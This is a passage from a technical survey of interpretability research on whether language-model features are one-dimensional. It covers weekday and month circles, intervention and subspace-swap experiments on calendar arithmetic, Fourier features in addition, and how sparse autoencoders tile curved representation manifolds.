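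Engels and colleagues estimate the separability index from activations by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid and trying 1,000 angles. Without the grid, a turn of 44 degrees instead of 45 would give the four seasons four different values on each axis, and the mutual information would jump from 0 to 2 bits. For the mixture index, they search for the best band by gradient descent.

Neither index has a natural cut-off. In their tests on artificial data, Engels and colleagues describe one cloud with 26 per cent of its points in the best band as likely to be a mixture, and another with 18 per cent as unlikely to be one. By that standard, a perfect heptagon would be wrongly classed as a likely mixture. Comparing a feature with others in the same model is more informative than looking at its score alone. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, *Notes on Geometry Papers* puts most groups of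 related latents below 0.2 on separability and above 0.4 on the mixture index. The group for weekdays stands out from these.

### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues use irreducible features to revise the superposition hypothesis. Instead of a sum over nearly perpendicular directions, the activation becomes

h = V₁**f**₁ + V₂**f**₂ + V₃**f**₃ + …

Each **f**ᵢ is a sparse, irreducible, low-dimensional feature, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that unit vectors from two different subspaces have a dot product of at most some small δ. Features can still be one-dimensional, in which case Vᵢ has a single column.

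Only directions in different subspaces have to be nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring weekdays on a heptagon are about 51 degrees apart, so a unit vector for Monday has a projection of 0.62 on the direction for Tuesday. The original hypothesis rules out seven separate features that overlap this much, but the new one allows them as a single feature, as long as the plane they lie in is nearly perpendicular to everything else.

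Features with more dimensions take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit in a space can still grow exponentially with the space's dimension. However, the exponent in the number they guarantee is inversely proportional to the square of the subspace's dimension, so replacing lines with planes divides it by four. Their upper limit is far higher, so we don't know how much the number that fit actually falls. If the guaranteed number is close to the true one, training should strongly favor fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

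*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) takes a similar view of vision models, treating an activation as a sparse sum of points, each from its own low-dimensional region.

### Whether two directions would do as well

One could object that multidimensional features make no difference to the inventory, since directions span every subspace. Two axes reproduce every point in the weekday plane exactly, so the inventory could have two entries for it. Engels and colleagues accept the mathematics, and call their hypothesis a stricter version of the original because one can always write a multidimensional feature as a sum of lower-dimensional ones. Olah adds in an Anthropic note that such features leave most evidence from probes and steering unaffected. Anyone who looks for a single meaning, such as Monday, still finds a direction for it.

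The objection holds for reconstruction, but an inventory also needs entries that people can interpret one at a time. The table shows the readings for the seven days of the week on two axes, with the first pointing at Monday, and again after we turn both by 20 degrees.

| Day | First axis | Second axis | First axis, turned | Second axis, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
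| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.70 | 0.72 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.54 | −0.84 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.32 | −0.95 |

On the first axis, 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday, and −0.90 could mean Thursday or Friday. After the rotation, each day has a different value, but the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, so the axis is hard to label. A person inspecting either entry alone would not learn that the model represents the days of the week as a cycle.

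The choice of axes is also arbitrary. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the general argument. Rotating the coordinates within a subspace and adjusting the directions to match leaves the subspace, the reconstruction and the feature's overall strength unchanged. Two teams could therefore list different axes for the weekday plane and share no entries, even though both sets reproduce the activations perfectly. The seasons are an exception, because only a few pairs of axes make their coordinates independent or mutually exclusive.

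Listing every meaningful ray would avoid the choice, but a continuous feature has infinitely many. Olah suggests that continuity would be some evidence that a feature is multidimensional, for example if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The definition of irreducibility does not require continuity, though filling in the gaps between the weekdays would lower the mixture index.

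Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue, to the contrary, that the directions are not arbitrary. They prove that if a sparse dictionary of well-behaved single directions describes a model's activations exactly, and the inputs are rich enough, no other exact dictionary is as efficient. Any smaller one must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. "Rich enough" means that when a set of features is active together, their strengths vary freely and do not all fall within a finite number of smaller subspaces. The two weekday coordinates fail this condition because the seven days, at any intensity, lie on seven lines through the centre of the plane. The theorem assumes that features are one-dimensional and vary freely, so it cannot settle whether a model's features meet that description.

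Peng and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries recur in every larger SAE they trained, up to about 131,000 entries. These SAEs were for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The result is good evidence that many directions are stable, but a stable direction is not necessarily a separate feature. A latent for each weekday could recur in the same way if the activations form seven tight clusters.

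Evidence also suggests that the grouping is hard to recover once a dictionary has separated the directions. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, generated artificial activations from 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. They compared an SAE with a block-sparse featurizer, a similar network whose entries are small subspaces that switch on or off as a whole. Both had the same number of parameters. On average, the best-matching SAE latent explained 36 per cent of the variance in a feature's contribution to the activations, and the best-matching three-dimensional block explained 77 per cent.

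That comparison favours blocks, since a single latent cannot cover a plane. A fairer comparison groups the SAE's latents after training. The better of two grouping methods raised the SAE's score to 65 per cent when features occurred independently and to 59 per cent when some tended to occur together. The blocks scored 77 per cent in both cases.

Larger units can instead merge separate features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had combined as many as three separate linear features, so a three-dimensional entry does not prove that the model has a three-dimensional feature. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun claim that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional. That claim depends on showing that the blocks cannot be split into separate features.

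### Statistical and causal definitions

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not rest on interventions. Whether a feature counts as separable therefore depends on the text as well as the model. If summer and winter were four times as common as spring and autumn, the best rotation would leave 0.28 bits of mutual information between the two coordinates, and the seasons would no longer be separable. Latitude and longitude have the same problem. Most towns near 50 degrees south are in Patagonia, so knowing that a town is at that latitude narrows down its longitude considerably.

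The statistics may also not reflect how the model uses a feature. Suppose a later layer depends only on whether the day is a Saturday or Sunday. It can project onto the direction halfway between those two days, where both have a projection of 0.90 and no other day has one above 0.22. One direction is enough for this layer, even though the day-of-week feature is irreducible.

A layer that computes the next day of the week has to rotate the point by 51 degrees, so each new coordinate depends on both old ones. For the seasons, a layer could update the two features separately, because whether days will be longer than nights next season depends only on whether they are getting longer now.

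In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a causal definition of a multidimensional representation. The test replaces the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model's answer always changes to the answer for the other prompt, they call the subspace a representation space. The whole activation space passes trivially, so the definition uses the smallest subspace that passes. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional.

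This definition suits an inventory better if the entries are meant to be steps in a computation. Engels and colleagues did not make it their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search for unknown features. They searched with the statistical indices instead, and separately used interventions to test whether models use circles for weekdays and months.

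## Weekdays and months as a test case

Calendar words are the most closely studied case of a feature that may need more than one direction. Since 2024, researchers have found that several language models represent weekdays and months in circles. Experiments from 2026 suggest that, at least for the models and tasks tested, models don't do calendar sums by moving around these circles, and the points between Monday and Tuesday have no meaning.

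### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles with a search that did not specify what to look for. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a circle with many overlapping latents, so a cluster of latents with similar directions might mark a multidimensional feature. They applied the search to SAEs for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, a larger open model, in three steps:

1. Group the latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
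2. Run the SAE on text and rebuild each activation from one cluster's latents alone, skipping activations where none of them is active.
3. Find the perpendicular directions along which the rebuilt points vary most (their principal components), and compute the separability and mixture indices in the planes that neighbouring components span.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" ranked 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The cluster for days of the week came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. In each of these clusters, the words lie around a circle in calendar order. The ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. With another formula, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

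The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the cluster is active. Stronger activations lie further from the circle's centre, so the shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring, and each day's activations lie along a ray of the cone.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they do not know why. Most such features might have more than two dimensions, the clustering might miss them, or there might not be many.

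### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues then asked whether models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
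| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot use them to do the sums.

For the two models that could do the task, the researchers changed the activation at the day or month token. Suppose the prompt asks about Monday and the aim is to make the model answer as if it had asked about Friday. The intervention works as follows:

1. Collect the activations at the day token in one layer, and keep only the five principal components. Call the matrix that extracts them W.
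2. Fit a linear map P from these five numbers to a plane, so that day number α lands as close as possible to the point c(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
3. Take the average activation over all prompts, x̄, and shift it within the plane until it sits exactly at Friday's point: x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(Friday) − PWx̄), where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P and turns a change in the plane back into a change in the five components.
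4. Put x* in place of the real activation, let the model finish, and compare its scores for the original answer and for the answer that would follow from Friday.

Everything outside the plane is set to its average value, so the two coordinates in the plane are the only information about the day left in the new activation. They are calculated from the formula for a circle rather than taken from a real prompt about Friday.

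The researchers compared setting the point on the circle with swapping in the whole activation from a real Friday prompt, swapping in only its five main components, and using the average alone. In early layers, setting the point had almost the same effect as swapping the whole activation, and usually more than swapping the five components. The comparison with the five-component swap is uneven because that swap leaves the rest of the activation in place, where traces of Monday can weaken its effect. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

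A plane fitted to the task might work only because of the fitting, so Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral 7B with the plane from the SAE cluster, which they had found without reference to the task. At layer 8, the average difference between the two answers' scores was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane (negative values favour the new answer). When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had no useful effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This is good evidence that the SAE cluster corresponds to structure in the model.

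They also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day the model output. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The interventions support the weaker claim that a point in the plane is enough to specify the day in the prompt. A later layer could map each of the seven points to a number, such as Friday to 5, and compute the sum by some other method.

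### Adding six to August

Small networks trained only on modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock face) place each number at an angle on a circle and combine the angles. A language model could work with the calendar in the same way, answering "what month is six months after August?" by moving half a turn around the circle from August.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 82 per cent of such month questions correctly, and found that the model uses a different method. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

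To trace the sum, they first located the information in it. Take two prompts, "six months after October" and "two months after April". If some small subspace of the activation holds the starting month and nothing else, swapping that part from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for such a subspace by optimisation. It adjusts a set of perpendicular directions, with the model itself held fixed, until the swap gives the expected answer as often as possible. If the columns of R are the directions, h the activation of the prompt under test and h′ that of the other prompt, the swap is

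h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

The researchers then measured how often the swap works on prompts not used in the optimisation. They used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the interval at the last token succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. This MLP appears to combine the two inputs. The same layer did this for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6 + 8 =", which suggests that all four tasks share a mechanism.

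Swaps between tasks tested that suggestion directly. When the researchers moved the answer information from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated month question, the model answered February. These swaps worked at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers an unmodified question correctly. When the researchers instead moved the information from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model never output a month, and it gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases where it output 114 instead of 14.

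The most telling result is that sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March, produced different numbers when the researchers moved them into an ordinary addition prompt. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so a model that had worked out the answer on that circle could not have distinguished them. Even when the model got a month question wrong, moving its sum into the addition prompt produced the correct number in 63 per cent of cases (30 for "twenty months after October"). Many of its mistakes therefore happen after the addition, when it converts the sum to a month.

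An optimised subspace can produce effects that a model's ordinary processing would not, so success at the task it was optimised for is weak evidence. The swaps between tasks are stronger evidence, because the researchers fitted the subspaces to each task separately and never optimised them for transfer from sums to months.

Feucht and colleagues also found a circle across the layers at the token that names the starting month or day, as Engels and colleagues had. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the swaps show that information about the answer is present at that token from layer 18.

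The two sets of results are consistent if we account for token position. Engels and colleagues intervened at the input token, in layers before the model copies the day elsewhere, where the circle represents the starting day or month. The model does the addition later, at the last token, using numbers. A second circle, representing the answer, forms only after the addition. This account applies to Llama 3.1 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently. They also left out questions that count backwards or ask for the distance between two months, and did not examine how the model converts 14 into February.

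### The circles inside the addition

The calendar circle is absent from the addition, but other circles are not. A Fourier feature represents a number n by its position in a cycle of length T:

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

The point goes around the circle once every T steps. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit of a whole number, and one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already described such features for ordinary sums. They found that language models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles that numbers go around repeatedly as they increase. In one model, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine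 parameters fitted the last token's activations better than the first 27 principal components did.

When a layer adds two angles, it has to mix their coordinates, as in the step from one weekday to the next:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Neither axis of the circle is therefore a usable unit on its own.

Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for Fourier features to ordinary sums, trying every period up to 150. They reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which suit base-ten numbers. They then used these probes to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such shifts succeeded across months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to make the features ten times as strong as usual, so the model may also represent the sum in other ways.

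The computation relies on unusually few neurons. In layer 18, 28 neurons (about 0.2 per cent) write strongly into the subspace for the answer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent, with most of the drop coming from sums of two large numbers.

These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes into the plane for its own period. A neuron in Llama takes two projections of the activation, passes one through a smooth function similar to a ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other, so it can combine two inputs. In questions about hours, the first projection of one neuron in the period-5 group responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the interval is one more than a multiple of five, so the neuron responds to "six hours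 after 15:00". Each neuron in the group contributes a vector in the plane, and these add up to a vector that points at the remainder when the starting hour plus the interval is divided by five.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle represented time continuously, Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Olah would count such continuity as some evidence for a multidimensional feature.

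Engels and colleagues checked this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late version lay closer to the next day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reported smooth changes in behaviour as well, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations over questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, one for each day. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that are not neighbours,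 and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

Both routes end at the same activation, so the choice between them matters only if the intermediate points matter. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the smooth route as evidence that the curve shapes behaviour. They also found that distances along the curve correlate with differences between the model's outputs at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. But those correlations describe how the days and months relate to one another, and don't show whether the model ever uses the parts of the curve between them.

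Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the stretches directly. Using the same model, they moved the activation in equal steps around a similar curve, but at layer 2 and at the day token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly.

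The results differ because the interventions were made at different layers. Layer 28 is close to the output, so changing the last token's activation there changes the next-token scores almost directly. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gives some probability to each, whether or not the model ever uses values between days. The effect of an early intervention passes through the layers that interpret the day, and those layers treat nearby points as the same day. Gupta and colleagues also found the staircase at layer 2 on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, so it does not depend on the choice of sentences.

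They also measured how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where this sensitivity is low. Around the weekday circle, the sensitivity has seven low points, one at each day, and the low regions extend inwards and outwards from the days like spokes. For changes along the circle, the model was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. For changes in all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30, and GPT-2 XL showed almost no difference, at 1.01. The scores for weekday names account for a good part of the pattern in the output, though masking them did not remove it. The sensitivity measurements alone are suggestive at best.

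The test with clock times is stronger. For sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. The remaining 0.2 per cent shifted the days in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

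Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the circle to predict the time of day. They used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A change of the same size along a late-versus-early direction, with the direction's component along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the circle.

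Points between two days do not appear to represent uncertainty about the day, because prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not produce them. When two days were equally likely, the activation stayed near the spoke of one of them and moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre.

The researchers also looked for natural text that might fall between the days, in 49,678 web excerpts that each end with the name of a day. The scatter around each day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only about 0.90 radii apart, so many excerpts appeared to fall between days. The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters remained, which showed that the preceding text had mostly moved all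 seven days together without turning the circle. The subtraction assumes that later layers can also separate the day from this common shift, which is plausible because the model must recognise the day in every context.

These results make the weekdays look more like seven one-dimensional features than a continuous variable. Each day has a direction, and the distance along it seems to reflect how clearly the text indicates that day, as a feature's strength would. However, the seven directions are far from perpendicular, and independent features would not explain why they lie in calendar order. The result may also be specific to weekdays. Gupta and colleagues point out that the concept takes only seven values, and they leave continuous properties such as colour to future work.

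### Why the calendar forms a circle

If the model doesn't use the calendar circle to do addition and doesn't use the gaps between days, something else must explain why the circle exists. Two papers from 2026 attribute it to the training text.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency of words i and j together, training makes the dot product of two vectors approximately equal to their association:

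wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January relates to March as June does to August. The table of associations then has the same row twelve times, shifted by one place each time. The principal components of any such table are sines and cosines, so month number x has the coordinates

(a₁ cos 2πx/12, a₁ sin 2πx/12, a₂ cos 4πx/12, a₂ sin 4πx/12, …)

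The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster. The first two coordinates make the circle, and the others add ripples that a two-dimensional plot does not show. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in large language models.

A circle of months is therefore only approximately two-dimensional. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. In that case, by the formula for such a table, the plane of the circle accounts for at most 63 per cent of the variance among the twelve vectors, and the rest is spread over nine more dimensions. The faster the association falls off, the smaller the plane's share. If different months had no association at all, the twelve vectors would be perpendicular and each month would have its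 own direction.

The circle is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left May out of this plot because it is also a common verb.) A handful of seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", was enough to recover the order, but number words, which have no season, were not. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words appear. Deleting 144 entries from the table has little effect because thousands of others carry the same pattern.

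Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, start from the theory of superposition and arrive at the circle. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary appear in a passage. The true features are known because each word is a feature that is either present or absent. With 1,000 dimensions available, the twelve months formed a circle.

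Interference between features can help a network when the features tend to occur together. A passage that mentions December probably mentions Christmas, so if the two directions overlap, December's contribution makes the reconstruction of "Christmas" more accurate. When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. The network can therefore save capacity by giving related words similar directions. Each month occurs most often with its neighbours, so the months end up in a circle. The standard account of superposition treats interference as an error to keep small, which would push the months apart instead.

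This arrangement depends on the number of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with twelve features correlated in a cycle. The networks arranged the features in a circle when they had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when they had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature got its own perpendicular direction. In the networks trained on real text, the months also became almost perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, but Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement.

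### Whether one-dimensional features survive

In Prieto and colleagues' network, the circle consists of twelve separate one-dimensional features, each with its own direction and strength, so a list of twelve entries would be correct and complete. A linear readout recovers the features with 98 per cent of the variance explained. The list would have to allow for directions that overlap a great deal, because the overlap is not merely error but helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

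By contrast, if the circle comes from a hidden variable shared by the months, "ski", "beach" and many other words, as Karkada and colleagues propose, the natural entry is the time of year, with January and July as two of its values. The two explanations start from the same co-occurrence statistics and predict almost the same geometry, so finding the circle doesn't show which is right. Examining the space between the named points could. Gupta and colleagues' results favour separate features for weekdays, but they did not test months, where seasonal words might lie between the named points.

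Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record the presence of something from those that record a value, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. Correlations in the data can arrange presence features in a circle, but value features form circles and maps because the network computes with those quantities, even if the inputs are uncorrelated. In a network trained on modular addition, keeping only the subspace of the relevant sines and cosines preserved 94 per cent accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to 3 per cent.

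Prieto and colleagues define each value feature as a single number that a linear probe can read, so by their definition the sine and the cosine are two one-dimensional features. But those two axes are as arbitrary as any in the weekday plane. Shifting the calendar by one month leaves the statistics unchanged but turns the circle by 30 degrees, so the statistics give no basis for choosing one pair of axes over the same pair turned by 30 degrees. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this symmetry argument from cycles to other kinds of symmetry, including one that relates major and minor chords.

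Networks trained on modular addition do not use a single pair of directions either. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes each first-layer neuron by the formula cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′), where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers. The phases φ and φ′ determine the neuron's direction on each number's circle, and they vary from neuron to neuron. An inventory with entries for the sine and the cosine would list only two of the many directions the neurons use.

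In Llama's addition, the Fourier feature with period 2 is an exception. For whole numbers, its sine is zero and its cosine is 1 or −1, so it lies on a line, and a single entry for "the sum is even" describes it fully. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons that write along this line in opposite directions, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Setting both neurons to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. For the last digit of the sum, the model uses a circle with ten positions, and no single direction in that plane orders the digits from 0 to 9.

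## How a dictionary of directions represents a curved feature

An SAE can reconstruct a circle accurately even though each of its latents has only one direction. The number of latents it uses depends on the circle, the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary. Counting the entries in an inventory therefore does not tell us how many features the model has.

### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature contributes a point on a circle of radius 1 to the activation. A dictionary has n directions spaced evenly around the circle, and only the latent whose direction is nearest to the point is active. The best value for that latent is the point's projection onto the direction, cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This leaves an error of length sin θ. The error is largest for points halfway between two directions, where θ = π/n. With 7 directions, the largest error is sin(π/7) ≈ 0.43, and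 its square is 19 per cent of the point's squared length. With 32 directions, that share is about 1 per cent.

If two latents can be active at once, four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly. Every point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of these directions. For example, the point (−0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times left plus 0.8 times up. Left and right need separate directions, as do up and down, because a latent's value cannot be negative.

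| Latents | Active at once | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Average sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.064 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 4 | up to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |

With the usual SAE loss and a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1, the exact four-latent dictionary has an average loss of 0.127, while the 32-latent dictionary has a lower loss of 0.103. When λ is 0.01, the four-latent dictionary has the lower loss, 0.0127 compared with 0.0132. The better dictionary for the same circle therefore has either four or 32 entries, depending on the sparsity penalty.

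A still larger dictionary with one active latent would have a lower loss than both, because its error approaches zero while the sum of its latent values stays close to 1. Dividing the circle into smaller pieces therefore always lowers the loss, although the reduction soon becomes tiny.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A representation manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a feature's value varies, such as the weekday circle. Tiling covers a manifold with many latents, each active on one stretch of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tiling with a more compact solution called capture. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error, and the group has no more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

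The dimensions that count here are those the manifold spans: two for a circle and three for a helix.

Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold between them with little overlap, like the 32 latents with one active at a time. In dilution, several latents are active on each stretch, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. No small group can then reconstruct the whole manifold, and many latents carry the same information. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretation because it preserves the manifold's shape, but a person looking at individual latents could not see any organisation.

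All three can occur with low reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the SAE's loss which one has occurred. To study them in a setting where the true manifolds were known, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time.

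With very few active latents, the SAEs broke each manifold up and shared latents between unrelated manifolds. At intermediate settings, small groups of latents spanned individual manifolds. With many active latents, the representation became diluted. The paper reports the best capture at about four active latents, but groups of related latents were clearest at 8 to 16. The higher range makes more sense because four of these manifolds span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, which is more than four latents can cover.

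The researchers next tested Llama 3.1 8B, using residual stream activations from layer 19. They trained five types of SAE, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and collected prompts that varied one property at a time, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a year. For each manifold, they repeatedly added the latent that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured the manifold, explained variance would have levelled off once the number of latents reached the manifold's dimension. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, it levelled off only well beyond that point, which indicates dilution.

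The test is somewhat too strict. The dictionary for the circle reconstructs it exactly but fails the definition of capture, because it uses four latents for a two-dimensional subspace. Any dictionary with non-negative values needs extra latents to cover a subspace in every direction, so part of the excess in Llama would arise even in an ideal SAE. That cannot explain the patterns in individual latents, though. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. An inventory entry such as "years ending in 7" would describe its latent correctly but would not show that the model arranges the years along a helix.

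Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling accounts for several known complaints about SAEs. Steering with one latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may explain why such steering is unreliable. Descriptions of single latents may be confusing because each latent covers only a fragment of the curve. Differences between dictionaries could come from different tilings of the same shape. When they compared SAEs of different types, individual latents matched poorly, but the positions the SAEs assigned to points on a given manifold matched well.

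### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a dictionary has split a curve across several latents, one could try to regroup them after training. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering latents with similar directions. But this method is unreliable because latents for the same curve can have very different directions. The latents for right and up in the four-latent dictionary are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, the same as for two unrelated latents. If seven latents cover the weekday circle, the cosine similarity between Monday and Thursday is −0.90.

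Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once we know the state of every other latent. The coupling therefore leaves out indirect associations. For example, latents for umbrellas and for wind speed will be correlated if both are active in weather reports, but their coupling will be zero if a latent for weather reports accounts for the whole correlation.

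The signs of the couplings also distinguish the three cases. Couplings are positive between latents that capture a manifold, because they are active together, and negative between latents that shatter it, because they exclude one another. Dilution produces positive couplings between latents on the same stretch of the manifold and negative ones between latents on different stretches.

Bhalla and colleagues compared measures of association by taking the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and checking whether each measure grouped the nine latents correctly. The Ising model's couplings gave clear groups, while similarity between directions and correlation between activation values did not. The probability that one latent is active given that another is, a much simpler measure, did about as well as the couplings. With only nine latents, the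 test supports grouping latents by which are active together rather than by how similar their directions are, but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler measure.

Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, none of which had been specified in advance. It also found an unexpected group whose latents track the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text.

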